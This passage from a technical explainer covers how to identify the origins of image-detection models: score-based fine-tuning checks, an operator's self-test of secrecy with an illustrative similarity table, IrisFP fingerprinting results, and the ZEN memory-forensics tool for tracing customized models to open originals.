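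The experiments covered services that return only labels. Checking is easier when a detector returns precise scores, because even light fine-tuning should slightly change the scores of many ordinary images. A client could record those scores before handing over the model and later look for changes larger than a difference in hardware or software would cause. The provider couldn't easily treat these images differently because they would look like other customers' images. Rounding the scores would weaken this check, and a provider could still avoid it by switching models between tests.

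### How an operator can test its own secrecy

An operator that runs the comparison against its own service should use an ordinary customer account, because the scores in its internal logs may be unrounded or computed without some of the image preparation steps.

The database should include any public model from which the operator built the detector, other public detectors with the same backbone or similar training data, and a good number of unrelated ones. It should also include the exact model behind the service, which no outsider has, as a check on the test itself. In a made-up example, the class-centred similarities might be:

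| Database entry | Similarity to the service |
|---|---|
| The exact model behind the service | 0.98 |
| The public detector that the operator fine-tuned | 0.74 |
| Another public detector with the same backbone | 0.41 |
| The closest of 40 unrelated detectors | 0.38 |

An outsider using a threshold of 0.60 would correctly name the public detector's family, so the service leaks that information. How much this helps an attacker depends on the arguments about secrecy in an earlier section.

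If even the first entry fell below the threshold, the operator couldn't yet conclude that the service was safe. Rounding or noise might be hiding the model, or the operator might have prepared the images incorrectly. Repeating the comparison with the unrounded internal scores would help distinguish these explanations.

If a test finds no match, different candidates, inputs or measures might still find one. In the IrisFP experiments, for example, IPGuard had an AUC of 0.067 on adversarially trained copies of a digit classifier, which means that unrelated models nearly always looked more like the original than its copies did. UAP, which adds the same alteration to many different images, had an AUC of 0.946 on the same copies. An operator who had tried only IPGuard would have thought such a copy was well hidden.

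Operators should try several measures and probe sets, including contested images, and repeat the test whenever they update the service. They should also repeat it when new public detectors appear, because a close match for the service may not exist yet.

### Identifying a model from inside the machine

Georgia Tech describes a tool called ZEN as a way to identify the origins of proprietary "black-box" AI models. "Black-box" has a different meaning here, because the investigators lack the model's source code and documentation but have a snapshot of the physical memory of the computer running it. A customer who sends images to a web service couldn't use ZEN without that snapshot.

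*Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) describes ZEN, which searches a snapshot of the computer's memory for the network's layers and the program code that runs them. ZEN then compares both with a library of known open models and picks the most similar one. Encrypting the model's files doesn't prevent this, because the computer has to decrypt the model in memory before running it.

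ZEN identified the right original for all 21 models in a test of seven open models and 14 customized versions of them. One customized version of YoloV5, a network that finds objects in images, had a similarity of 0.94 to the original and an average similarity of 0.15 to the other models in the library.

The code was often more informative than the network's structure. A customized version of YoloV8 was closer in structure to YoloV5 (similarity 0.58) than to YoloV8 (0.46), but its code was closer to YoloV8 (0.63) than to YoloV5 (0.15). Someone who sees only scores doesn't have this kind of evidence.

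The perfect result applies only to closed-set identification, because every system's original was in the library. ZEN also doesn't use the values of the weights, so it can't distinguish two detectors that use the same code but were trained on different images, though comparing their scores could.

Oygenblik and colleagues suggest using ZEN to enforce software licences. In a test, it traced YoloV10 to YoloV8 with an overall similarity of 0.77 and listed code that the two share. An investigator could use such a list to show a court which functions a company had reused, and this is more concrete evidence than a high correlation between scores.

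The tool assumes that nobody has tampered with the snapshot and that the hardware doesn't encrypt its memory. The current version handles only systems written in Python. An operator can normally stop outsiders from taking a snapshot of a detector that runs on its own servers, but it has much less control when the detector is installed on customers' machines, and rounding the scores wouldn't help.
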